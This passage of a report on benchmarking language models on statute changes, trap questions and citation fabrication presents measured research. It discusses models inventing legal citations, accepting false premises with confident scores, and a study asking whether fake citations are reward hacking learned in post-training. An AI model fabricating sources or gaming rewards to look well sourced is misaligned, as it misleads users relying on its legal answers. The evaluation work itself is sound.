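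The 40% score is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions, probably because the questions were designed so that the old law gives a different result. A model that applied the old law perfectly would get nearly every outcome wrong. ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for using the right version of the law on only 16 questions, so at least 30 of its 46 right outcomes came without a fully correct version. Some of these may have come from errors that cancelled out, as in the reply that treats an email as written form.

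The 0% for reasoning counts only perfect marks, and the model's average marks for reasoning and version were around 0.2. Even when given the right statute, the two models earned full marks for reasoning only about half the time, so the fair comparison is between 0% and about 50%, which is still a very large gap.

Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 far more than ChatGPT-5.1, whose outcomes improved on only eight questions. Each model chose whether to search. ChatGPT-5.1 may have skipped the search because it was confident in the old rule, or it may have searched and found outdated pages.

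Retrieval worked best. The system read the date from the question, discarded every version not in force on that date, and passed the most relevant provisions to the model. Whether the system chose provisions by similarity to the question, as in the table, or from the statute's table of contents made no significant difference. Removing the date filter substantially lowered accuracy on a subset of the questions. However, the filter would discard the version that governs the 2023 shop lease.

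### Why the refusals earned nothing

Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 22 of the closed-book questions with a single line stating that the information provided was insufficient. The prompt had instructed models to reply this way when they lacked information. But these replies earned no points, because all four criteria assess legal content and a refusal contains none.

Giving credit for abstentions could reverse the ranking. If an abstention scored the same as a correct outcome, Claude would have 50 acceptable replies and ChatGPT-5.1 would have 46. If an abstention scored 0 and a wrong outcome lost one point, ChatGPT-5.1 would stay ahead, with −23 points against −37. But neither model gave an answer with fully correct reasoning, and requiring it under the same scoring would put Claude ahead, with −93 against −115. Evaluators therefore have to decide both what counts as correct and how to score abstentions.

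The 22 refusals seem to have had more to do with the lack of legal texts in the prompt than with the date of the amendment, so they don't prove that Claude could tell which laws were too new for it. The prompt also told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and the closed-book setting provided none. Taken literally, this instruction required models to refuse every question. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, refused 25 of 113 closed-book questions about older German law, which it could have learned in training.

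Answerable control questions would have helped settle this. The questions about older law could have served as controls, but Prior and colleagues tested different models on each set of questions. Researchers running such a test should instruct the model to answer from memory and to decline if it doesn't know the law as it stood on the relevant date.

### When the older version governs

The reverse test uses the same generator but sets the facts before the amendment. In one example, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The model must say whether the order was lawful. It was not, because section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure then required a judge's order unless delay would put the evidence at risk. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order the sample themselves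 for certain traffic offenses. A model that applies the current law will wrongly call the order lawful.

Of the 197 questions of this kind, 84 require combining several provisions. In one, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million. The question asks whether the company can recover the full loss, so a model can answer correctly by guessing "no". Asking how much the company can recover would make a lucky guess less likely and would distinguish answers based on the old law (€1 million) from those based on the new law (€1.2 million).

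Three newer models took this test. Closed-book, on the 113 questions that turn on a single provision, the shares with full marks were:

| Model | Outcome | Version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 12% |

These errors are harder to interpret than the post-cutoff ones. A model might know both versions and choose the wrong one, or it might never have learned the old one. Direct questions would help distinguish these cases. *LexKairos* (2026), a later benchmark, includes tasks on when a version took effect or which version was in force on a given day. If a model names the 2017 version correctly but still applies today's rule to the blood sample, it remembers the old version but fails to apply it.

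Prior and colleagues also looked for a general bias toward recent law. They split the questions at October 2014 and found that models did slightly better on the later ones, by 0.04 to 0.06 points on average. The gap was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. They conclude that search engines, which favor recent pages, are a more likely cause of the gap than what the models learned in training.

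The reverse test complements the post-cutoff test by catching models trained to assume that the law has probably changed. Such a model might do better on the tenancy question but would then fail the blood sample question. The gold answers need more care, however, because older law doesn't always govern older events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that newer provisions can apply retroactively to fill gaps or better protect a party's rights. Prior, Hof and colleagues explain that in German criminal law, courts compare the law at the time of the offense with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient one.

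### Using the method again

The models in the study date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The questions are also less useful for testing newer models, because Anthropic has since trained models on later data, up to August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The method has lasted better, because an evaluator can move the cutoff date forward and run the generator again. The main limit is the supply of amendments. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, an evaluator working in early December would have only about five months of new law, and more than half of the generated questions may fail review. The evaluator would probably need more than six statutes to get another 115 questions.

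## Trap questions about Saudi and European data protection law

Unlike the German questions, which all have an answer in the statute book, a trap question asks for a provision that does not exist, so any specific reply is wrong. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) mixes trap questions with ordinary ones about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. It has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English.

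The GDPR dates from 2016 and the Saudi law from 2021, with amendments in 2023. All the models tested came out later, so neither law is a post-cutoff document. The Saudi law serves as an example of a text that models have learned poorly. Their training seems to have taught them that it exists and what such laws usually contain, but not which article does what. A new rule on a familiar subject poses a similar problem, except that the training data may not mention the rule at all. The question designs can therefore be used for post-cutoff documents, but the error rates may differ.

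### Four types of question

| Type | Questions per law | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which article of the GDPR governs erasure? | Article 17 |
| True premise | 9 | Does Article 29 of the Saudi law govern transfers of data abroad? | Yes |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification to the supervisory authority? | No, it governs data portability |
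| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach? | None |

The false-premise questions detect models that accept whatever the user assumes. The true-premise questions are controls for them, since a model could otherwise pass by always answering "no". The direct questions are controls for the trap questions.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) requires more than declining to answer when a question contains a false premise. One of its example questions is why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, though she joined the majority. A reply that declines to discuss the case without a citation fails, because it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. That standard is fair for a famous case from 2015. But if a question assumes that the November HIPAA rule gives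 clinics 25 days, a closed-book model can't detect the error, so the most it can do is reply that it can't confirm the figure.

### How the traps work

Each trap tests a guess about how models go wrong. The questions here paraphrase four of the designs.

| Trap | Question about the Saudi law | Why no article answers it |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline from the implementing regulations | Which article sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | Article 20 requires the report but leaves the details to the regulations |
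| A repealed article | What does Article 32 cover? | Only the word "Repealed" remains |
| A right from another law | Which article lets people restrict the processing of their data? | The GDPR has this right, but the Saudi law does not |
| An invented threshold | Which article limits storage to five years? | Article 18 gives no number and requires destruction once the data is no longer necessary |

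Anyone can check most of these answers in *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the English text on a Saudi government website. The 72-hour deadline is in Article 24 of the implementing regulations, which *PDPL Implementing Regulation Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) reproduces. A briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia issues Implementing Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023), also attributes the deadline to the regulations.

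The first trap is easy to adapt. For example, the question "Which section of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act sets the 45-day limit?" has no answer, because the HHS rule sets that limit, not the Act.

Proving that a law lacks a provision is harder than finding one it contains. One researcher checked all of Alrajeh's gold answers against the official texts, and at least one trap still looks doubtful. It treats data portability, roughly the right to take one's data to another service, as absent from the Saudi law. But Article 4 lets people request their data in a "readable and clear format", and according to a comparison of the two laws on LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' blogs, the Saudi law has a portability right with a different scope and conditions. A model that answered "Article 4" would lose the point even though some lawyers would agree with it. The right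 to restrict processing is a safer choice for a trap because, according to the same comparison, the Saudi law has no specific right of that kind.

A wrong answer about the repealed Article 32 can be outdated or confused rather than fabricated, although Alrajeh counts any subject that a model attributes to the article as a fabrication, "with zero ambiguity". Any such answer is wrong about the current law, but one that accurately describes what the article said before its repeal is outdated. An answer that connects Article 32 with data protection officers may come from the regulations, whose own Article 32 is about them. Evaluators can separate these mistakes from content that appears in neither source by checking answers against the repealed text and the regulations. If the repeal came after the model's cutoff, an outdated answer is the error to expect.

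### Marking by article number

The prompt told models to answer only from the actual articles of the law and to reply in a fixed format that a program can read. It also offered an explicit "no_such_article/unsure" option, so no model had to name an article. The program then compared each reply with the gold answer, without a language-model grader. It would mark these invented replies to the 72-hour question as follows:

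| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| No such article, or unsure | Correct |
| Article 20 | Fabrication: the article exists but is not the gold answer |
| Article 24 | Fabrication, for the same reason |
| Article 57 | Invention: the law has no article with that number |

There are three more categories. Attributing a subject to Article 32 counts as a repealed-article fabrication, and saying "yes" to a false premise counts as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The third is abstaining on an answerable question, which earns no credit, but Alrajeh reports it separately because it is the safest kind of failure.

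This kind of marking takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it treats all mistakes alike, even though some are worse than others. Article 20 of the Saudi law does contain the duty to report a breach. An answer that cites Article 24 of the law has the right number but the wrong document, since that article of the law covers credit data. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, has a separate category for errors about a source's rank, such as treating an administrative regulation as a law. It has another for citing the right article but the wrong paragraph, which a program that checks only article numbers would miss.

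Applying this marking to new rules causes a bigger problem. On a trap question, "no such article" and "unsure" earn the same credit. But when the question is about a real article in a document published after the model's training cutoff, a model that answers "no such article" is denying that the article exists, while one that answers "unsure" is abstaining, so the evaluator needs to code the two answers separately.

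### What three models did

Alrajeh ran the test from 5 to 7 July 2026 on three models that anyone can use for free: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Limits on free use stopped collection at 372 of the 720 planned replies. The replies were collected in random order, so the missing ones should make the results less precise but not bias them.

| Model | Replies, out of 240 | Direct questions correct, GDPR | Direct questions correct, Saudi law | Fabrication on all Saudi questions |
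|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 42% |

The gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance, although Gemini's 40% is probably based on only about ten replies. When asked directly which Saudi article applies, the models cited the wrong one 60% to 77% of the time. The language of the question made no consistent difference, since Nemotron was slightly more accurate in English and GPT-OSS in Arabic. The problem is therefore the models' knowledge of the Saudi law rather than their Arabic.

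On the traps, the models abstained in 89.3% of replies about the GDPR (about 50 of 56) and 50.0% of those about the Saudi law (about 31 of 62). The GDPR figure is weak evidence that models abstain when they lack knowledge, because a model that has learned the GDPR well can recognize that an article doesn't exist. The Saudi figure is more relevant to evaluating models on new rules, but it may overstate how often they abstain when they lack knowledge. On direct Saudi questions, at most a third of any model's replies can have been abstentions. The wording of some traps, such as those about a duty that applies to every company "without exception", may also have made them easy to spot.

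Results for individual traps come from very small samples. Models attached a deadline from the regulations to an article of the law in six of nine replies (66.7%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. The fabrication rate on direct questions was higher, at 77%, although Alrajeh calls the 66.7% the highest in the study. Models supplied a subject for the repealed article in two of four replies, which is compatible with almost any true rate. The replies also aren't independent, since all 118 trap replies come from at most 36 questions, put to several models in two languages.

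The models accepted a false premise in 10 of 52 replies and rejected it in 33. They confirmed only 57.7% of the true premises, so not all the rejections reflected knowledge. These results combine the Saudi law and the GDPR. If the models did nearly as well on the GDPR here as they did elsewhere, they must have got well under half of the Saudi items right.

Stated confidence did little to distinguish fabrications from correct replies. Of the 90 fabrications, 91% had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 for fabrications and 0.95 for correct replies, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the fabrications would also remove most of the correct replies.

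The wrong article numbers also looked plausible. On answerable Saudi questions, 40% of them were within three articles of the right one. Models cited some articles for all sorts of subjects. They wrongly cited Article 13, which covers what people must be told when a company collects their data, 12 times. On trap questions about rights that have a well-known GDPR article, none of 15 replies used the GDPR's number, so an evaluator who looked only for traces of the GDPR would have missed these fabrications.

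### Looking up every citation

Alrajeh suggests that a product should check every cited article against the official text before showing the citation to the user. The check would have to compare the article's subject as well as its number, because the models mostly cited article numbers that exist. This requires an index of what each article covers, which Alrajeh compiled for the Saudi law.

An evaluator who checks only whether a cited section exists can work on a much larger scale. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark built from Thai court decisions, looked up every section that 33 models cited. Its statute collection holds 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws, with the dated versions of each. A citation counts as invented if the collection doesn't include the law or if the law has no such section.

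A law missing from the collection may still be real, so the researchers don't score citations that the collection can't confirm or rule out. These include citations to ministerial regulations, royal decrees it doesn't hold and repealed laws whose text it lacks. Real instruments missing from the collection therefore never count as invented, but a model can also make up a ministerial regulation without affecting its score.

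When models answered from memory, the rates varied enormously:

| Model | Invented share of checked citations |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B-A3B | 53.0% |

About four in five of the invented citations were to laws that do not exist, and the rest were to nonexistent sections of real laws. The models at the top of the table are much newer and stronger than the ones Alrajeh tested, so the Saudi results are a poor guide to what the best systems do now. But the two rates measure different things, because Alrajeh counts a real section cited for the wrong purpose as a fabrication and the Thai check does not. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero because every section it cited exists, but some of those sections may have been irrelevant.

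Most of the cases and laws in NitiBench+ are older than the models, so it is not a post-cutoff test. An evaluator who applies its method to new rules needs a collection more recent than those rules. If the collection ends in September 2026, a correct citation of a law passed that November will look invented. An index of subjects also goes out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that after two years, 2.3% of the citations in their earlier benchmark no longer matched the current law.

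### Real documents and invented ones

A trap question is about an invented provision in a real law. An evaluator can also invent the whole document, as Bang and colleagues invented animals and products for HalluLens. They made 8,000 names by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against databases of real names. For another 1,950, two language models generated names of businesses, events and products, and a third combined them, because models often recognize names they have generated. A web search then confirmed that nothing by those names existed.

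GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the others. The two sets also differ in subject, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests building a fake regulation from real parts, such as a real agency, a real statute and the usual form of title. Answerable questions are also needed to interpret these rates. Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 7% of the invented names on average, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but it also declined 57% of questions about Wikipedia pages, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

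Invented names seem to be a reasonable substitute for obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) generated more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist, including legal terms such as "reversion nullius". Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real names, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. That comparison excluded legal terms because none of the real ones was rare enough.

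Their check for non-existence passed any name that did not appear in a large collection of text ending in 2023, so a real regulation issued in 2026 under a new title would also pass. An evaluator who invents regulations should search the official journal on the day of the test and avoid titles close to anything an agency has proposed.

Invented documents can't show whether a model wrongly denies that real ones exist. A model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score on HalluLens's invented names. The test therefore needs to pair each invented document with a real new one of the same type, from the same agency and with a similar date.

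Results for the real and invented halves of each pair should be reported separately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines whether training a model on documents about invented things weakens its ability to tell them from real ones. It pairs invented things with real ones of the same kind, such as minerals or rivers, and measures the probability the model assigns to each being real. Before training, the averages were 0.946 for the real things and 0.008 for the invented ones, a gap of 0.938. One training method cut the gap to 0.620. The average for real things never fell below 0.946, so the average for invented ones must have risen to about a third. The gap alone would not show whether the model had started to doubt real things or to believe in invented ones.

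A closed-book model whose training data covers neither a new regulation nor an invented one has no grounds for treating them differently, so the gap between its responses to the two should be close to zero from the start. If it abstains on the real rule but denies that the invented one exists, the real rule may have leaked into its training data, or the invented title may sound fake.

A correct reply depends on both the date in the question and whether the rule exists. The "HIPAA Voice Recording Rule" in these examples is invented.

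| Date in the question | Real rule | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff | "60 days, counting the extension." | "I know of no HIPAA Voice Recording Rule from 2021, and I doubt that HHS published one." |
| After the model's cutoff | "I have no information about a HIPAA rule from November 2026. It may be too recent for me, so check the Federal Register." | "I have no information about a HIPAA Voice Recording Rule from November 2026. It may be too recent for me, so check the Federal Register." |

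For the later date, the answer "HHS has published no such rule" is true of the invented rule, but the model would be guessing. The evaluator should record this answer separately from an abstention and check what the same model wrote about the real rule.

An abstention can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about related things and 11 included something false. For example, a model might decline to describe the Voice Recording Rule and then add that HHS proposed it in 2025. The model should get credit for abstaining, but it made up the proposal.

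## How the wording of the question changes the rate of invention

Evaluators have to choose the wording around a test question as well as the question itself, because the same model can invent answers several times as often under one wording as under another. The prompt can contain only the question, or it can also allow the model to say it doesn't know, or ask for a source.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which kept the models and questions fixed and changed only the prompt. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis plan were public before any model answered a question. It covers court cases and research papers, and the real ones all date from before 2023, so it is not a post-cutoff test.

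### Nine hundred questions and four prompts

The 900 questions divide evenly among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Within each subject, a third concern well-known works, a third concern obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third have no correct citation.

Twelve open-weight models from three families (Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B) answered the questions. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions. Developers make the post-trained versions by training the base model on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and then in a final stage that produces the released model.

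Each model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 replies.

| Prompt | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Citations expected | A request for at least two academic citations in a standard format |
| Abstention permitted | A statement that admitting uncertainty about a source is better than guessing |
| Length matched | A request for at least three substantial paragraphs, with no mention of sources |

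The length-matched prompt is a control, because a longer answer has more room for citations whether or not anyone asks for them.

A program looked up the 40,840 resulting citations in bibliographic databases and in CourtListener, an archive of US court decisions. Its results matched hand labels on only 46% of a sample, so a language-model grader with web search reviewed every citation the program had not confirmed. A later hand check of 20 citations the program had accepted found that 8 were fabricated, and the grader then reviewed 6,852 of the accepted citations.

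On 150 citations that Naboulsi labeled by hand, the grader caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were. Partway through the work, it also became more likely to call a citation fabricated. The differences between prompts are therefore more reliable than the rates of fabrication.

### Rates under each prompt

A reply counts as a fabrication if at least one of its citations is false. The table gives the percentage of replies that were fabrications, for all twelve models combined.

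| Questions | Neutral | Citations expected | Abstention permitted | Length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 38.7 | 48.4 | 11.3 | 45.3 |
| Medical | 43.5 | 54.5 | 14.5 | 43.9 |
| Legal | 17.9 | 53.7 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| Well-known works | 16.2 | 44.9 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Obscure works | 29.4 | 50.9 | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| No correct citation | 55.0 | 60.8 | 13.9 | 68.1 |

Asking for citations nearly tripled the rate of invention even for well-known works, where real sources were easiest to recall. Asking for a long answer clearly raised the rate mainly where no correct citation existed, and there it raised the rate more than asking for citations did. A model asked about a post-cutoff document also has nothing to recall, so an evaluator should ask for a "thorough" answer in every probe or in none.

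Base and post-trained models responded differently, which the combined figures don't show. Among the nine post-trained models, the invention rate rose from 39.5% under the neutral prompt to 68.9% when the prompt asked for citations, compared with 47.1% when it asked only for a long answer. Among the three base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 15.8% to 2.5%, but mostly because the models stopped citing anything. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, the rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

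Some of the increase occurs because a reply with more citations has more chances to include a false one. Replies averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt included a request for them and 0.87 when it did not. If each citation had a 40% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with one citation would count as a fabrication 40% of the time and a reply with two would count 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Adjusting for the number of citations shrank the effect considerably but did not remove it. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting both the share of citations that are false and the share of replies that contain a false citation.

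The study's title raises the possibility that training has rewarded models for looking well sourced. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that post-trained models follow instructions and so will cite something when told to.

Allowing models to abstain lowered the rate of invention in every row, and the share of replies with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Some of the lost citations may have been correct, but checking this would require control questions that the models could answer.

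Models also differ in how they respond to an instruction not to guess. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked three small models for the authorities cited in US court opinions, with and without this instruction. Among replies that mostly or entirely missed the right authorities, the share that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 98.3% for Mistral 7B. Correct citations stayed near zero under both prompts.

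### Citations that nobody could verify

The legal rate under the neutral prompt, 17.87%, is less than half the academic rate. This difference does not show that models are less likely to invent legal citations, because far more legal citations could not be verified. CourtListener has gaps, so Naboulsi recorded cases missing from it as unverifiable to avoid counting real but obscure decisions as inventions. After the grader's review, 9.37% of legal citations (1,524 of 16,263) were still unverifiable, compared with 0.10% of academic and 0.15% of medical ones. Unverifiable citations do not count as fabrications, and replies that cite nothing else are excluded from the analysis.

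Unverifiable citations could explain a good part of the gap between law and the other two subjects, but probably not all of it. Suppose a quarter of these 1,524 citations came from the neutral prompt, all of that quarter were false, and each was the only false citation in its reply. Then 381 more of the 3,600 neutral legal replies would contain a fabrication, which would raise the rate to about 28%.

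The grader may also have been too lenient with legal citations. It had no access to CourtListener, and it judged nearly half of them after a single search each. One search can confirm that a case exists without confirming the cited volume and page number.

When the prompt asked for citations, the rate of invention in legal replies tripled to 53.7%, above the academic rate and almost level with the medical one. Legal replies then averaged 1.94 citations, compared with 1.23 for academic and 1.28 for medical replies, so part of the increase comes from citing more. Counting every unverifiable citation as false slightly increases the effect of asking for citations on post-trained models, relative to base models, so the main finding still holds.

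In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) could not resolve 36% to 61% of the academic citations they checked, depending on the model and prompt. They examined 35 of the unresolved citations by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still undecidable. Treating all the unresolved citations as harmless would therefore have missed many fabrications, and treating them all as fabricated would have overstated the number.

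In a test on regulations, it is safest to report two fabrication rates, one that counts unverifiable citations as acceptable and one that counts them as false. The two rates should be close if the questions ask about the text of a named rule, because the evaluator can look it up. They will be further apart if models also cite guidance letters or unpublished decisions.

### The Taiwanese statute test

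Legal questions can lead models to cite provisions even when the prompt does not request citations. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention citations. On 118 civil-law questions, each asked five times, the models named specific articles in 71% to 96% of replies.

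A second version of the prompt added one sentence, which allowed a model that was unsure of the article number to reason without it.

| Model | Correct answers, before | After | Replies naming an article, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 72.4% | 96.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 42.5% | 79.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.3% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 5.3% |

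With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemma dropped almost all of their citations with no loss of accuracy. Those citations probably had little value, since the three models had named the governing article in only 8% to 11% of their original replies. Qwen had named it in about 53% and kept more of its citations. About 86% of the other three models' replies without an article number still referred vaguely to the law, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". The added sentence removed claims that an evaluator could check, but it may not have made the reasoning any better supported.

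In a separate test, Liao gave the models an article number and asked them to recite the full provision. Liao told them to mark any wording they were unsure of, to say if they did not remember the text, and not to make anything up. GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty about every civil-law provision and Llama about 92%, while Qwen did so for 10% and Gemma for 9%. Yet GPT-4o-mini cited the statutes in nine out of ten ordinary answers, so a high abstention rate under one prompt does not guarantee caution under another.

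### Why keywords are a poor test of uncertainty

Those admission rates come from keyword rules. A reply with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I do not know" counted as admitting uncertainty, and any other reply that supplied statutory text counted as confident, whether or not the text was right. Two people checked 50 of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, so the rules seem to detect the phrases well. But Gemma's 9% admission rate could mean that it gives the provisions correctly or that it invents them freely. A reply with a page of invented text could also count as admitting uncertainty if it expressed doubt about one phrase.

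Searching for hedges such as "probably" would miss most of the guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, so hedging is only a weak sign of error.

A language-model grader can recognize abstentions in any phrasing, but it needs a clear rule for replies that hedge and still give an answer. The grader prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues used doesn't count direct answers as abstentions if they lack sufficient caveats, so a heavily hedged guess could still pass as one. Chen and colleagues are stricter, requiring that the reply state that the model is uncertain or can't identify the authority, and that it not offer a specific case as the answer. The equivalent for regulations is to count any reply that gives a figure for the new rule as an answer,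 however much it hedges.

### One probe in three wordings

Suppose the fictional country of Norland publishes a Shellfish Labeling Regulation in November 2026. Section 14 gives importers 21 days to report a mislabeled batch, up from 10 under the old regulation. An evaluator could word the closed-book question in three ways.

| Wording | Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Under Norland's Shellfish Labeling Regulation of November 2026, how many days does an importer have to report a mislabeled batch?" | What the model does by default |
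| Permissive | The same question, then "If you do not know this regulation, say so instead of guessing." | Whether the model can abstain when the prompt allows it |
| Citation demanded | The same question, then "Cite the section that sets the deadline." | What the model does under pressure to show a source |

A model that has never seen the regulation might give a stale answer to the first prompt ("10 days"), abstain on the second ("I don't know this regulation") and fabricate an answer to the third ("15 days, under section 9"). The third prompt also asks for a section number, which the model can get wrong too, so the evaluator should mark it separately from the deadline.

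The permissive wording may also lead models to abstain when they could answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true/false logic questions. Three models chose it about a third of the time, and their accuracy fell by 20 points on average. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had declined to answer, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. Offering a random word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. The Norland probe therefore needs a control question about the old 10-day limit, with the same permissive sentence attached.

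How often models give citations in reply to neutrally worded questions depends on the questions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to research questions that did not request any. Most replies to the neutral questions in Naboulsi's study contained one, probably because those questions were about particular works.

Naser found that all ten models tested invented more references when asked for "recent" ones than when asked for "seminal" ones. Zhao and colleagues found that restricting Claude Sonnet to citations from recent years cut the share they could confirm from 38% to 12%. Probes about new rules have to include a recent date, so the date should appear in the same form in all three wordings.

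Rates measured with different wordings cannot be made comparable with a conversion factor. In Naboulsi's study, asking for citations tripled the legal rate but raised the academic rate by only a quarter. Wording can also change which model looks more cautious. Under the original prompt used by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-14B named a specific authority in 89.8% of its failed replies, compared with 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. With an instruction not to guess, the figure was 69.9% for Qwen and 62.7% for Llama. Many published tests also combine different wordings. Alrajeh's questions on Saudi law, for example, asked for an article number but offered "unsure" as a reply.

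An evaluator with enough time should run all three wordings on the same probes and controls, publish the exact prompts, and compare models only on the same wording. Adding a stated penalty for wrong answers changes the prompt again, so it needs its own run. An evaluator with time for only one wording should use the one closest to the product's real use. A compliance tool that must attach a section number to every answer should be tested with the wording that demands a citation, because a low invention rate under the permissive prompt would be weak evidence of how the tool will behave.

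## Graders that are themselves out of date

When a language model grades the replies, its own training cutoff matters too. GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models could not grade the HIPAA question from memory any better than they could answer it, so they would probably reject the correct answer of 45 days and accept the outdated answer of 60 days.

Errors like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose a system with web search gives the new figure on 80 of 100 questions and the old figure on 20, while a closed-book model gives the old figure every time. A grader that relies on the old rules would score the first system 20 and the second 100.

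### When the grader has the gold answer

Giving an out-of-date grader the gold answer doesn't always help, because some graders ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to mark replies against a supplied answer, then replaced that answer with a wrong one. A grader that followed its instructions would accept a reply that matched the substitute. On science questions with a random substitute, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. Accuracy fell most on replies that matched the substitute, which graders often rejected.

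With a plausible substitute, which is closer to replacing 60 days with 45, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the same questions. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points with either kind of substitute, so the choice of grader matters a great deal. Changing the prompt was less dependable than changing the grader. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's 48.7-point drop to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

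Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops for facts that change quickly, perhaps because models are less confident about them. This is only partly reassuring for regulations, because a grader may treat a limit that stood unchanged for years as a settled fact.

### Real documents flagged as inventions

A gold answer covers only what the question asked. If a reply also cites a guidance letter or a second rule, the grader has nothing to check that citation against and may rely on its training data instead. The closest evidence comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tests tools that look for invented references in research papers.

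The main collection has 2,526 references, and nearly all the real ones are to papers from 2021 to 2023. A supplement adds 148 fabricated references and 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. Each model, working from memory, labeled every reference valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The table shows, for eight of the 12 models, the share of real papers each model labeled hallucinated, excluding those it labeled uncertain.

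| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

False alarms at this rate would greatly inflate the measured rate of fabrication. Suppose a model cites 100 new documents, 20 of them invented. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, GPT-5.1 would flag about 19 of the invented documents and 61 of the 80 real ones. The evaluator would report a fabrication rate of 80% when the true rate was 20%.

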